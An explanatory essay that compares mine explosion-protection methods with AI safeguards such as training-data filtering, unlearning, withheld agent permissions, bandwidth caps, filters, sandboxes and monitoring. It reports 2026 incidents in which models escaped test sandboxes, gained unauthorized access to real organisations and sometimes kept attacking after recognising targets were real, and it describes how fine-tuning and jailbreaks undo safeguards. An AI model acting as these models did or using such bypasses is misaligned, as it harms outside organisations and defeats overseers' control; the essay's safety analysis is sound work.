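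According to the same article, every method is meant to ensure that an explosion requires at least two independent faults in the same place at the same time. A shared cause can defeat this. Sea air can corrode all the boxes on a platform at once. A broken earth connection can disable every Zener barrier that uses it, and a compressor that draws in gas can send it into every cabinet it supplies. If hydrogen appears in a plant that bought its equipment for propane, both the boxes and the intrinsically safe circuits may be inadequate, even in perfect condition.

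Pressurization is the easiest method to check in place. A technician can make the area safe, cut off the air and see whether the power goes off. The technician can also measure a barrier's resistance and earth connection, but this does not show whether a cable elsewhere touches another circuit. A technician can measure the joint on a box but can't set off an explosion in a working plant to test it.

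*Methods of Protection in Hazardous Locations* describes two ways manufacturers have dealt with this problem. North American practice was to test a prototype with a large safety margin and not test production boxes that matched it. European practice was to test the prototype with a much smaller margin and then test the production boxes too. Testing each box can catch a bad casting, and a large margin also helps with damage that happens later, but neither makes up for a missing bolt.

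### Safer equipment or a safer mine

The comparison so far has been between individual devices. NIOSH's question was whether cheaper methane monitors might make a mine as a whole safer, even if each monitor had less built-in protection.

Another invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose explosive gas builds up in a mine ten times a year, and each undetected build-up has a 1 in 1,000 chance of igniting. If a few expensive monitors detect half of the build-ups, an explosion would happen about once in 200 years on average. If many cheaper monitors detect nine out of ten, it would happen about once in 1,000 years. The cheaper monitors would cancel that gain only if they themselves ignited at least one build-up in 2,500.

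The argument depends on how much such monitors cost and how well they work, which NIOSH poses as open questions. Regulators also have good reason to be cautious, because the mine would give up some protection built into the equipment in exchange for an active system that somebody has to calibrate and repair. If the extra monitors were neglected, the mine could end up with weaker equipment and no better detection.

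NIOSH suggests assessing the whole system with methods like those in IEC 61508, a standard that grades safety controls by how reliably they must work. That would at least include the monitors' failures and benefits in the same calculation, but it would need good failure data.

This conflict has arisen over respirators, where a rule meant to prevent explosions also affected the risk of lung disease from dust. In July 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Mine Operators Request Changes to Air Respirator Compliance* (2025) reported at least 14 petitions to MSHA, most of them for permission to use battery-powered respirators that the agency had not approved. The mine operators argued that these would give miners better options for protection from the dust.

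In August 2026, MSHA proposed to let the Fossil Rock Mine in Utah use two such respirators in areas that require permissible equipment. The conditions in MSHA's *Petition Docket No. M-2026-009-010-012C* (2026) include continuous methane monitoring during use, weekly examinations and switching the respirators off at 1.0% methane.

The decision supports only part of NIOSH's argument. Both respirators already had certificates for level ia. In *An Evaluation of the Relative Safety of U.S. Mining Explosion-Protected Equipment*, Calder, Snyder and Burr (2017) had compared this kind of protection with MSHA's criteria and concluded that it is at least as safe, and MSHA cites that conclusion. The approval system was keeping out equipment that MSHA considered safe enough, so the case does not show that weaker protection is worth accepting.

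A regulator has to look beyond the device itself. MSHA's investigators found that one respirator, when less than six inches (15 cm) away, interfered with the wearable part of a proximity detection system, which helps protect miners from moving machines. Miners must learn to keep the two apart. The batteries meet UL 1642 or a similar standard, but UL 1642's crush test barely short-circuited the cells that NIOSH tried. MSHA's conditions include checking removable lithium batteries for damage and swelling, which may catch some bad cells but not a hidden internal defect.

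Surveying instruments are a better test of whether operating conditions can make up for weaker equipment. MSHA (2025) proposed allowing nonpermissible electronic surveying equipment in high-hazard areas of underground coal mines, provided it meets technical specifications and miners use it under set conditions. Mines would no longer have to petition for each use. MSHA still lists this rule and a similar one for respirators as proposals.

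### When each method is the better choice

Intrinsic safety is the better choice when a device can run on about a watt, especially if it has to keep working in gas or technicians need to adjust it with the power on. Pepperl+Fuchs recommends it for equipment that needs less than 30 V and 100 mA under fault conditions. It is a weaker choice if the device needs a large battery or contractors often rewire its junction boxes.

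A flameproof enclosure is better for high-power equipment that sparks in normal use, provided gas is only occasionally present. It also suits equipment whose internal faults are hard to predict, as long as none of them could cause a stronger explosion than the enclosure can withstand. It is a poor choice if people need to open it every week.

Pressurization is better for equipment that is too large for a flameproof box and too powerful for intrinsic safety. It is also useful where the gas may change, because overpressure keeps out hydrogen as well as methane. The purge still has to suit the gas, however. Pressurization needs a dependable supply of clean air and controls that are tested. If a sudden loss of power to the equipment would be unsafe, the cabinet also needs a backup air supply.

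One machine can use more than one method. *A Search-and-Rescue Robot System for Remotely Sensing the Underground Coal Mine Environment* describes a robot with intrinsically safe cameras and methane sensors, which can be exposed to the mine's atmosphere. The rest of its electrical equipment is in an explosion-proof box.

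## Which AI safeguards limit what a system can do?

A level sensor behind a barrier cannot ignite gas even if somebody shorts its wires, because the barrier lets too little energy through. The closest equivalent in AI is capability limitation, which means denying a system the knowledge, access or bandwidth it would need to do a harmful thing. A safeguard belongs to this class if the harm would still be impossible even if the system tried to cause it or a user asked for it.

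Three kinds of safeguard can limit what an AI system is able to do. A developer can leave hazardous knowledge out of a system's training data. An operator can withhold passwords and permissions from an AI agent, a system that takes actions such as running programs and sending emails. An engineer can cap a physical rate, such as a vehicle's speed or the rate at which data leaves a building.

Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson sorted engineers' safety methods into inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe failure and procedural safeguards. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, looks for a counterpart to each in machine learning. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) illustrates inherently safe design with an airship made safe by leaving out the hydrogen. For machine learning, it proposes models that people can interpret and models that ignore features with no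 causal link to the outcome. Those measures reduce mistakes on unfamiliar data, but they do little about a system that works well and could do harm. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) judges inherently safe AI to be far off and concentrates on safe failure and safety margins.

### Why refusal training fails the test

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, first learns by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, stores what the model has learned in billions of numbers called weights. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, some of which show it declining dangerous requests.

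Refusal training changes how a model usually responds but leaves its knowledge in the weights. For this reason, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) groups it with output filters. Users can recover the knowledge with a jailbreak, a request worded so that the model doesn't refuse. If they have the weights, they can also fine-tune the refusals away. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, reports the view that safety fine-tuning is often only a "wrapper" around capabilities that remain.

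Refusal training makes a model less likely to use a dangerous capability but leaves the capability in place. It is like connecting a level sensor to the mains through a switch that is nearly always off. The switch reduces the risk, but the circuit would not qualify as intrinsically safe, because the mains could still deliver enough energy to cause ignition whenever the switch is on.

### Leaving the knowledge out

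In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch to test whether filtering the training data could keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The filter sent any document with at least two terms from a list to a small classifier, a program that checked whether the document was about the unwanted subject. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage.

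The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. The test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%, while blind guessing among four options would score 25%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the strictly filtered models did no better than chance on it. Those models' general abilities showed no decline.

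The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text also did not restore the knowledge.

The filter could not stop a model from using information that someone supplied. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the summary of a particular biology paper. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. A search tool could supply such text automatically, bypassing the filter much as a mains cable bypasses a safety barrier if it touches a sensor's wires on the hazardous side. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the paper can also read it, so the model may add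 little. A model capable enough to explain the paper and combine it with many others could add more.

A second method, circuit breaking, did stop models from using the supplied text. It uses fine-tuning to scramble a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject. Combining it with filtering protected models better than either method alone, but no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the text. If each kind of attack counts as a fault, these models could withstand one fault but not the two that level ia requires.

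Filtering training data also seems to work better for removing facts than for removing tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because explaining a laboratory technique requires precise information, which appears in a small share of the training documents, whereas producing abusive text requires no special knowledge.

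### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that training on 300 million tokens to reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that the cost of computing would stop anyone, and think that good training data would be harder to get. Creating the WMDP tests and their accompanying documents cost more than $200,000. The filter loses most of its protective effect if an attacker already has suitable documents.

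Maiwald and colleagues tested a case where the data is public. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and can predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data that excluded viral proteins. The filtered models became worse at predicting viral proteins and stayed about as good on others. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance and cost at most $79, even for the largest model.

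Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, without any forbidden data, closed 63% of its original gap in predicting the effects of viral mutations. The same training helped the unfiltered model even more, so a gap remained. But a model may still learn about a subject from other data after a developer removes every document on it.

Filtering can have a much weaker effect than in *Deep Ignorance*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried it on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on harmless tests. Since guessing would score 25%, the model kept two-thirds of its advantage over chance. The classifier that had scored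 best on made-up documents was unhelpful on real ones, and adding it as a second check left the model with slightly more harmful knowledge than no filtering did.

More precise filters work better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases about medicine, which stood in for a dangerous subject, and kept the rest of each document. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth. Both effects grew with model size.

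These factors compare the compute needed to train from scratch, so they don't mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse, because a large enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a handful it finds with a search tool.

### Removing knowledge afterwards

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, which is the most expensive stage. Unlearning is a cheaper alternative in which developers train a finished model further so that it loses its knowledge of a particular subject. One widely used method, RMU, pushes the model's internal representation of that subject towards random values and is meant to leave everything else unchanged.

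The effects of unlearning usually don't last. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities that the unlearning method RMU had suppressed. The survey reports the conclusion that unlearning, like safety fine-tuning, mainly hides knowledge. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing RMU took a thirteenth of the fine-tuning needed to undo the removal of individual words.

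In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried a method between the two. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of those documents at regular intervals during pretraining to push the model away from the subject. The table shows how much medical text an attacker needed to bring a model with about 1 billion weights up to the level of an unfiltered one.

| Method | Tokens needed to recover | Compared with filtering documents |
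|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning (RMU) | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Filtering words and phrases | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20 |

Suppression during pretraining is clearly the best of these, but 2.09 million tokens, roughly the length of 16 novels, is only about 0.01% of the text the model was pretrained on.

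The amounts are also far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because the researchers measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical articles, which can improve just because the model picks up the articles' style. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions. The models and subjects also differed, so "resistant to fine-tuning" means little unless researchers also report the test and the size of the attack.

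Newer unlearning methods target this weakness. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes one, but warns that developers may rely too much on unlearning as a guarantee of safety.

### Permissions an agent never receives

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to process invoices. The agent can read them and prepare payments, but only a human accountant has the password that releases money. If a fraudster hid instructions in an invoice and caused the agent to attempt a payment, the bank would reject it because the agent doesn't have the password.

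Least privilege, a principle from security engineering, means giving each user or program only the permissions its task requires. It limits what an AI agent can do if something outside the agent checks the permissions. If the agent has the password and an instruction not to use it, the safeguard is no better than refusal training.

Withheld permissions are easier to verify than missing knowledge. A technician can log in with the agent's account, attempt a payment and see whether it fails. The technician doesn't need to understand how the agent works, and the test is just as valid if a more capable model replaces the old one.

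This safeguard depends on the agent having no other route to the same power. Someone may have left the password in a shared folder, or the agent may be able to change a program that runs with the accountant's permissions. An intrinsically safe circuit has the same weakness, because its barrier cannot limit energy from another cable.

Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent that can both read customer records and email strangers can leak all the records, which it couldn't do with only one of those permissions. Similarly, two intrinsically safe circuits can exceed the ignition limit if their wires touch. For an agent with 20 permissions, a reviewer would have to check 190 pairs, as well as combinations of three or more.

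### A cap on outgoing data

The closest match to an energy limit is a cap on how fast data can leave a computer system. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth from the secure systems that hold the model's weights. These limits rely on large models' weights taking up a lot of space.

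In an illustrative case, the weights take up 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) and the cap is 1 gigabyte a day.

| Situation | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|
| No cap, on a link of 1 gigabit per second | About 2 hours |
| Cap of 1 GB a day | 1,000 days |
| Same cap, weights compressed to a quarter of their size | 250 days |
| Same cap and compression, with four links that each have their own cap | About 62 days |

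Like the resistor in a barrier, the cap works even if no one recognises an attack. It slows copying by the same amount whether the culprit is an outside thief, a dishonest employee or the model itself. After 1,000 days, the stolen model would probably also be badly out of date.

But a slow leak of data adds up in a way that a small electric current does not. A spark that releases its energy too slowly never ignites the gas, because the heat escapes as fast as it arrives, so a barrier can pass its 93 mA for years. A thief who copies one gigabyte a day eventually has the whole file. A bandwidth cap therefore only delays the theft, and somebody has to notice it before the copying is finished.

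Anthropic says its systems look for unusual bandwidth use and block suspicious traffic. It hopes eventually to set bandwidth limits so low that a thief would find it very difficult to finish copying the data before being detected. The control therefore works partly like a resistor, which limits current, and partly like DART, the system that detects a spark and cuts the power.

The cap must be high enough to let customers receive their answers. A service that sends out 100 million answers a day at 2 kilobytes each needs 200 GB a day for them. A thief who could disguise stolen data as a tenth of that traffic would have the full terabyte in 50 days. Engineers can put the answers on a separate, closely watched link, but they cannot close that link.

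The cap also covers only the network, so it doesn't stop someone from carrying data out on a memory card, and a 1-terabyte card is smaller than a postage stamp. A forum critique, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that people with physical access to the machines in a cloud company's data centre could extract the weights there.

A cap on outgoing data that makes it slow to steal a model's weights does not prevent harmful answers. A limit of one gigabyte a day would still allow 100,000 sets of dangerous instructions at 10 kilobytes each.

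### When the useful system needs more than the limit

Intrinsically safe circuits carry too little power to run the pump. Limiting what an AI system can do creates a similar problem when the useful task and the harmful one require the same ability. A model with no knowledge of virology can't help design a vaccine, and one that can't find security flaws is of little use to people trying to fix them.

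The limit also affects neighbouring subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering alone raised the error on biology questions by about a third as much as the error on medical ones. Suppression during pretraining was more selective, with a ratio of about a seventh. Researchers can evidently reduce this side effect, but more precise filtering doesn't help a user who needs the missing subject.

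Developers can get around the ceiling by making more than one version of a model. Training each version separately would be very expensive, so Roland and colleagues built models with removable modules. During pretraining, text on a sensitive subject always updates a small module reserved for that subject and updates the rest of the model only some of the time. The developer can later switch the module off. In one experiment, a single training run replaced five by producing a model with 800 million weights and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. With a module off, the model did about as badly on that subject as one trained on filtered data, and a small amount of fine-tuning did not easily restore the ability.

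The reduced version would limit the capability available to ordinary users. But the developer still has the complete model, and has to vet anyone who wants to use it and protect it from theft.

### The inability argument after GPT-6 Astra

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) described four arguments a developer could make. The first, that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, is the only one that relies on limiting what the system can do. The others are that control measures would prevent a catastrophe, that the system could cause one but is trustworthy, and that credible AI advisers vouch for it.

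*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability, the argument that a model can't do serious harm, and that this argument would become less important as models crossed successive capability thresholds. In September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework, the first of its models to reach that level (*Path to Astra*). OpenAI therefore can't credibly argue that the full model lacks the ability to do serious harm in cybersecurity.

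The argument that a model is safe because it happens to be weak has failed. Miners once trusted their signal bells for a similar reason, until engineers began to deliberately limit the energy in the circuits. Developers can likewise limit what an AI system can do by adding a filter or withholding a permission, and these limits can remain when the next model is more capable.

Inability arguments are therefore still useful, but their claims have to be narrower. A developer might argue that a small model cannot help with a particular kind of weapon, or that an agent cannot move money from a particular account. A low test score is not enough to support the first claim, because a model can fail a test even when it retains the knowledge being tested. O'Brien and colleagues note that several researchers would accept resistance to many kinds of tampering as strong evidence that an ability is missing.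 That standard is hard to meet for a filter that can be reversed for less than $100.

### No ignition limit for knowledge

The main objection to the comparison is that most AI harms have no measured threshold. The IEC can publish tables of permitted currents, but nobody has measured how much virology a model can know before it becomes dangerous. Chen and colleagues lowered a test score, but nobody knows which score would be safe. Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet translates their models' scores into biological risk.

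The ignition limits are not exact either, but AI safeguards also have to withstand attackers, who can try many methods and keep the one that works. O'Brien and colleagues therefore acknowledge that their tests give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could extract. Attacks on AI models also keep getting better and cheaper to run, while methane's ignition energy does not change.

Evaluations can still measure how much it costs to defeat a safeguard. A developer can test a filtered model with fine-tuning, with supplied documents, and with both together, then report how much money and data it took to restore the missing ability. The developer can also add a safety margin, as the IEC does with its factor of 1.5, by testing with a much larger budget than any attacker is expected to have. The results would need a date. If the cost of an attack halved every two years, a safeguard that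 cost $100,000 to defeat would cost $25,000 to defeat four years later.

The cost of an attack shows how hard it is to restore an ability, but it is not a threshold for harm. People have to judge separately how dangerous the ability is and who would pay to have it.

The objection is weaker for the other two measures. An agent either has a password that releases money or it doesn't, and a developer knows exactly how many gigabytes a thief would have to copy to steal the model's weights. The hard part is finding every other route to the money or the weights.

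## Which AI safeguards exclude or contain, and how have they held?

A developer who wants a model to be able to find security flaws can't limit that ability at the source. The remaining methods are exclusion, as in the analyser cabinet, and containment, as in the motor starter. Exclusion keeps hazardous requests, users or settings away from a capable system. Containment lets the system act and relies on a boundary to stop any harm from spreading.

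### Sorting the safeguards

Vetted access is the simplest kind of exclusion. The developer checks who customers are and what they want to do before giving them a powerful model. A restricted release does the same for a whole model or for one feature, such as its cyber abilities. OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra and held the model back, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

A request filter blocks particular requests without shutting out the user. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's released models have classifiers that check requests and answers in real time and block prohibited cyber work, such as writing malware. Blocking a request is exclusion because the model never works on it, while blocking an answer is containment because the model has already produced the harmful text and the filter only stops it from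 reaching the user.

The usual tool for containment is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which a model can run programs. In a cybersecurity test, the model may attack dummy machines there. The sandbox limits which machines the attack can reach but doesn't stop the model from attacking, so it is containment, even though it resembles a set of withheld permissions. Cutting the sandbox off from the internet is also exclusion, because it keeps real targets away from the model.

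Staged deployment also belongs to both classes, because the early stages exclude most users and contain the harm if something goes wrong. OpenAI moves a model from research to its own employees and then to outside customers, with a safety review before each step. For Astra, OpenAI also required an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before wider internal use.

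| Safeguard | What it keeps out | What it keeps in |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted access, restricted release | Untrusted users | Nothing |
| Filter on requests | Hazardous requests | Nothing |
| Filter on answers | Nothing | Hazardous answers |
| Sandbox with no internet access | Real targets | The model's actions |
| Staged deployment | Most users and settings, at first | Harm from faults found early |

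OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which staged access helped. During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. The failures stayed inside the company, and OpenAI paused access, added tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

Monitoring doesn't fit either class. Like the pressure switch in the analyser cabinet, a program that reads a model's reasoning and actions prevents nothing until a person or another program responds to what it finds.

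### What failed in 2026

The developers' own documents describe three failures of containment:

- In July, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated environment during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).
- On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organisations during tests.
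- After a model in training reached the internet on September 20, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November statement.

Exclusion has also failed. In April, a few members of a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had gone beyond a contractor's systems.

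Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons also failed to cover some conversations because they were not running. Anthropic introduced them in May 2025 but did not apply them to conversations with its contractors until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The 133 million unfiltered conversations averaged about 400,000 a day. The danger was probably lower because the users were contractors rather than the general public.

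The table shows how long four of these failures lasted before somebody detected or fixed them.

| Safeguard | Time to detection or repair |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's filters on contractor conversations | 11 months |
| Isolation of the tests Anthropic disclosed in July | About 3 months |
| Isolation of OpenAI's tests in July | 11 days, after earlier warnings |
| Isolation of OpenAI's training run in September | 15 minutes |

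The boundary failed in September, as it had in July. But the monitoring had improved, and by then it covered all of OpenAI's training runs of this kind, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

These cases can't show whether exclusion or containment is more reliable. Nobody has published how many dangerous requests the filters missed, and a company that reviews its records will find more failures than one that doesn't.

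In the July cases, both companies were running the models without the filters their customers get, to measure the models' full abilities. Anthropic says its normal safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. OpenAI found afterwards that its normal instructions and software could reduce attacks on outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These are the companies' own estimates, but they suggest that containment failed when it was almost the only safeguard in place.

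Laboratories also have to set off explosions to test flameproof boxes, but they do it inside a second enclosure, the test chamber. Anthropic, by contrast, concluded that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment.

### The missing bolt and the battery

Anthropic's case resembles a flameproof box with a missing bolt, because the containment might have been good enough if it had been set up correctly. A misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, and neither Anthropic nor the outside company running the tests knew.

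Anthropic found the problem by reviewing 141,006 test runs, of which six, or about one in 23,500, had affected real organisations. A random sample of 16 runs would have had about a 1 in 1,500 chance of including one of the six. Checking whether the machines could reach the internet would have been much quicker than reviewing the runs.

US Rep. Casar's office wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That may be too harsh, since Anthropic found them in its own records, but it started looking only after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident.

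Anthropic now asks outside testers to run cyber evaluations without internet access by default and to verify the configuration before each evaluation, much as an operator purges a cabinet every time before turning on the power. Anthropic also reviewed recent tests in its own sandboxes and found several misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to harm outside the sandboxes.

OpenAI's July case is closer to the lithium battery in a box rated for methane. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but most of the damage was done by a highly capable research model it never meant to release. The environment was also meant to keep most agents separate, but they pooled their efforts. Similarly, the energy of one lithium cell is a poor guide to what happens when runaway spreads through 39 cells.

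Inspecting a box for missing bolts does not make it strong enough for a battery it was not designed to hold. For the same reason, OpenAI had to strengthen the boundary itself. It now runs high-risk programs in virtual machines, which separate them from the underlying computer, and no longer gives models live internet access during training.

NIOSH could measure how much gas a battery cell produces and calculate the pressure in a box before testing it. The comparison with AI is limited because nobody has a formula for calculating, from a model's test scores, how strong a sandbox it needs.

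The two kinds of failure can also occur together. OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its boundaries before the September incident, which IT之家 attributes to a configuration error, comparable to a missing bolt on an explosion-proof enclosure.

### Alarm or shutdown

A pressurized cabinet that loses pressure must shut down or sound an alarm, depending on the danger. Before July, OpenAI's test environment relied on alarms, although it held some of the company's most capable models.

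On June 27, two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff linked the activity to the same kind of test that later led to the breach. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. The report describes several such warnings, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on. There was no clear rule about what staff had to do after an alert.

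OpenAI's new rule is more definite. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The process could take an hour, which is slow compared with a pressure switch.

The response was faster in September, when the monitors flagged the problem within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. By November, OpenAI also had a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a command, according to IT之家.

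OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But its researchers had already studied the incident and improved their monitoring for that kind of behaviour, so the replay was probably an easier test than a new incident would be. A faster model might also leave less than 30 hours between the alert and the breach.

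Anthropic has chosen something closer to automatic shutdown for its internal cyber tests. If a classifier detects unexpected internet access or an attempt to escape, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is quicker, but the classifier has to be right without human help. In the related area of training-task review, Anthropic found that people had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives.

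In September, OpenAI proposed combining the two approaches. Under its proposal, a training run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports.

These rules apply when a monitor detects something, but filters and monitors can also stop working. A filter that is switched off raises no alarms, so it looks the same as a working filter that has found nothing. A purged cabinet avoids this problem with an interlock that keeps the power off until the purge is complete. Anthropic says it is building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than it intends. A similar control on the contractor conversations could have prevented the model from starting without its filters.

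An interlock still can't tell whether a working filter recognises what it sees, just as a pressure switch can't tell clean air from gas.

Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's system adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

### An explosion that changes

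The way methane burns doesn't change, but a sandbox has to contain each new model, so a test done with the previous model may no longer be valid.

Both companies now use the models themselves to test boundaries. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet and escape. Anthropic asks outside testers, before testing a model, to have it look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close human supervision and without internet access. This is a sensible equivalent of testing an explosion-proof box by setting off an explosion inside it.

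But the test has no safety margin. IEC testers apply 1.5 times the explosion pressure they measured, whereas a developer can't test a sandbox with a model 1.5 times as capable as its best one. The developer could make the test harder by giving the existing model more time, more attempts or the sandbox's plans, but nobody knows how much of a future model's advantage that would cover.

Models may also behave differently in tests than elsewhere. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under OpenAI's September guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested and set thresholds at which this blocks further work. In a later assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has added tests for the behaviour but still finds it hard to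 identify in advance.

A warning label on a flameproof box doesn't affect how the gas burns, but what people tell a model can change what it does. Anthropic told models in its test instructions that there was no internet access, so they mistook real systems for part of the exercise. The company now recommends telling a model not to use the internet, instead of claiming that it can't.

Impossible tasks also seem to push models towards the boundary. The test that led to the July incident had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Anthropic therefore asks testers to confirm that each task has a solution, and OpenAI is training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken.

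This difference can also make AI systems safer. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, the model concluded that its target was real and stopped, although it had already gained access. In another, an older model recognised that it was attacking a real system and continued. Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from three cases that were not a controlled comparison. But if developers can train models to stop reliably, they will reduce what the boundary has to contain, which designers of flameproof boxes can't do.

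### Could permission depend on exposure?

Zones are classified by how often gas is present. The nearest AI equivalent would be how often a system encounters something that could lead to harm, such as a dangerous request or an open route to a real target.

Suppose a public service receives 100 million requests a day, of which one in a million is dangerous, and its filter misses 1% of the dangerous ones. The filter would let through one dangerous request a day. On an internal tool that receives 10,000 requests a day, with the same share of dangerous ones, the same filter would let one through about every 27 years. It would be reasonable to demand a much better filter for the public service.

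Most existing rules depend on capability instead. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a model with High capability, and also during development for one with Critical capability. In a proposal reported on December 1, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman said companies should show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit, according to the Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026). They would base the limits mainly on how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that this measure is hard to compare between laboratories.

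Choosing safeguards by capability alone is like choosing a motor's enclosure by the motor's size without considering where it will run. OpenAI's other rules take the setting into account. In its November statement, the company says it judges at each stage whether its protections are sufficient for a model's "capabilities and access". Anthropic's rules for outside testers apply in full to cyber evaluations that partners run on their own systems, but not to customers whose models have the usual safeguards.

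A safety case would also account for the setting, because it applies only to a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A case for a chatbot would not automatically cover the same model with access to a company's network. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI asks for structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) can continue. Several senior managers would review the documents, each with a veto. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and its guidelines cover only this kind of training, not deployment.

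All of these rules grade the setting by the type of work or access, not by an estimate of how often a hazard will occur. Such an estimate would be hard to make because attackers, unlike gas, look for the weakest entrance. If internal tools had lighter protection, a thief would have a reason to steal an employee's password.

The 2026 incidents show a more serious problem with basing permission on exposure. The danger came from the model itself. Unlike a motor starter, which stays where it is installed, the model left the sandbox, and its exposure was then no longer what anyone had planned. Beforehand, a closed test with no outside users and no real targets would have looked like the mildest zone. Anthropic similarly says that a test range with only fictional scenarios may appear low-risk.

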